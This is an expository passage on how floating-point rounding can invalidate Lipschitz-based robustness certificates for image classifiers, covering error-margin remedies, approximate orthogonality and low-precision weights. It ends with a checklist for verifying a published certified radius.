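Murray then altered the MNIST network to make rounding matter, adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect from the class scores. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and offsets don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the original values. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image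 within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar alterations produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images).

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Let m be the exact margin at the original image x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Suppose that rounding changes the margin by at most E₁ at x and by at most E₂ at any image within distance ε. The argument has three steps:

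1. The exact margin m is at least the computed margin minus E₁.
2. At any image within distance ε, the exact margin is at least m − Lε.
3. The computed margin at that image is at least the exact margin there minus E₂.

The prediction is therefore safe if

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Murray bounds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the rounding error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the values. For a sum of 784 terms, the relative error is at most about 0.005% in float32 but can be nearly 50% in float16, so the bound is useless in practice for float16.

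The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but measuring the network's actual rounding error before deployment recovered most of it. Murray also made Gram iteration orders of magnitude faster by replacing exact fractions with 64-bit arithmetic, and added a bound on the rounding error. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the program used in the experiments.

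### Approximate orthogonality and low precision

An exactly orthogonal layer has norm 1, so it doesn't need a norm estimate. Many layers called orthogonal are only approximately so, and a certificate that assumes norm 1 is then valid only if no singular value exceeds 1. The Björck–Bowie iteration reaches orthogonality only in the limit, as Luo and colleagues note. One step replaces a singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which is at most 1 for every s between 0 and √3. Stopping early is therefore safe, apart from rounding error, if the starting singular values lie in that range. Parseval training takes much smaller steps. One correction reduces a singular value of 1.1 only to 1.09993, so a certificate that treats the layer as having norm 1 is invalid.

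Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers, its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Rounding to bfloat16 can change each weight by up to 0.4%. For a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix, a general worst-case bound on the resulting increase in the spectral norm is 12.5%. If the errors are independent, the increase should be below 0.5%, but a guarantee can't rely on that assumption. It is safer to run Gram iteration on the rounded weights that the network will use and to account separately for rounding in the network's calculations.

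### Checking a published certificate

A reader can check several details before relying on a published radius:

- **Norm and units.** An ℓ2 radius is not an ℓ∞ radius. The scale of the pixel values matters too. If preprocessing divides them by a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.14 after preprocessing is only 0.035 on the original 0–1 scale.
- **Padding.** A norm computed for circular padding covers only the frequencies on the image's grid, so it may be slightly too small for zero padding. For one ResNet18 layer, Gram iteration with circular padding gave 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding reached 4.41. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives a bound that holds for any padding.
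- **Upper or lower estimate.** Power iteration gives a lower estimate, so the authors should report how many passes they used and how they bounded the remaining error. Gram iteration gives an upper bound if the program also accounts for rounding.
- **Normalisation layers.** Published bounds often leave out batch normalisation. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned multiplier of 1, the layer amplifies that channel tenfold, and leaving it out can make the radius ten times too large.
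- **Arithmetic precision.** The certificate should apply to the weights and number format of the deployed network. A bound computed for float32 weights doesn't automatically cover a copy rounded to 16 bits.
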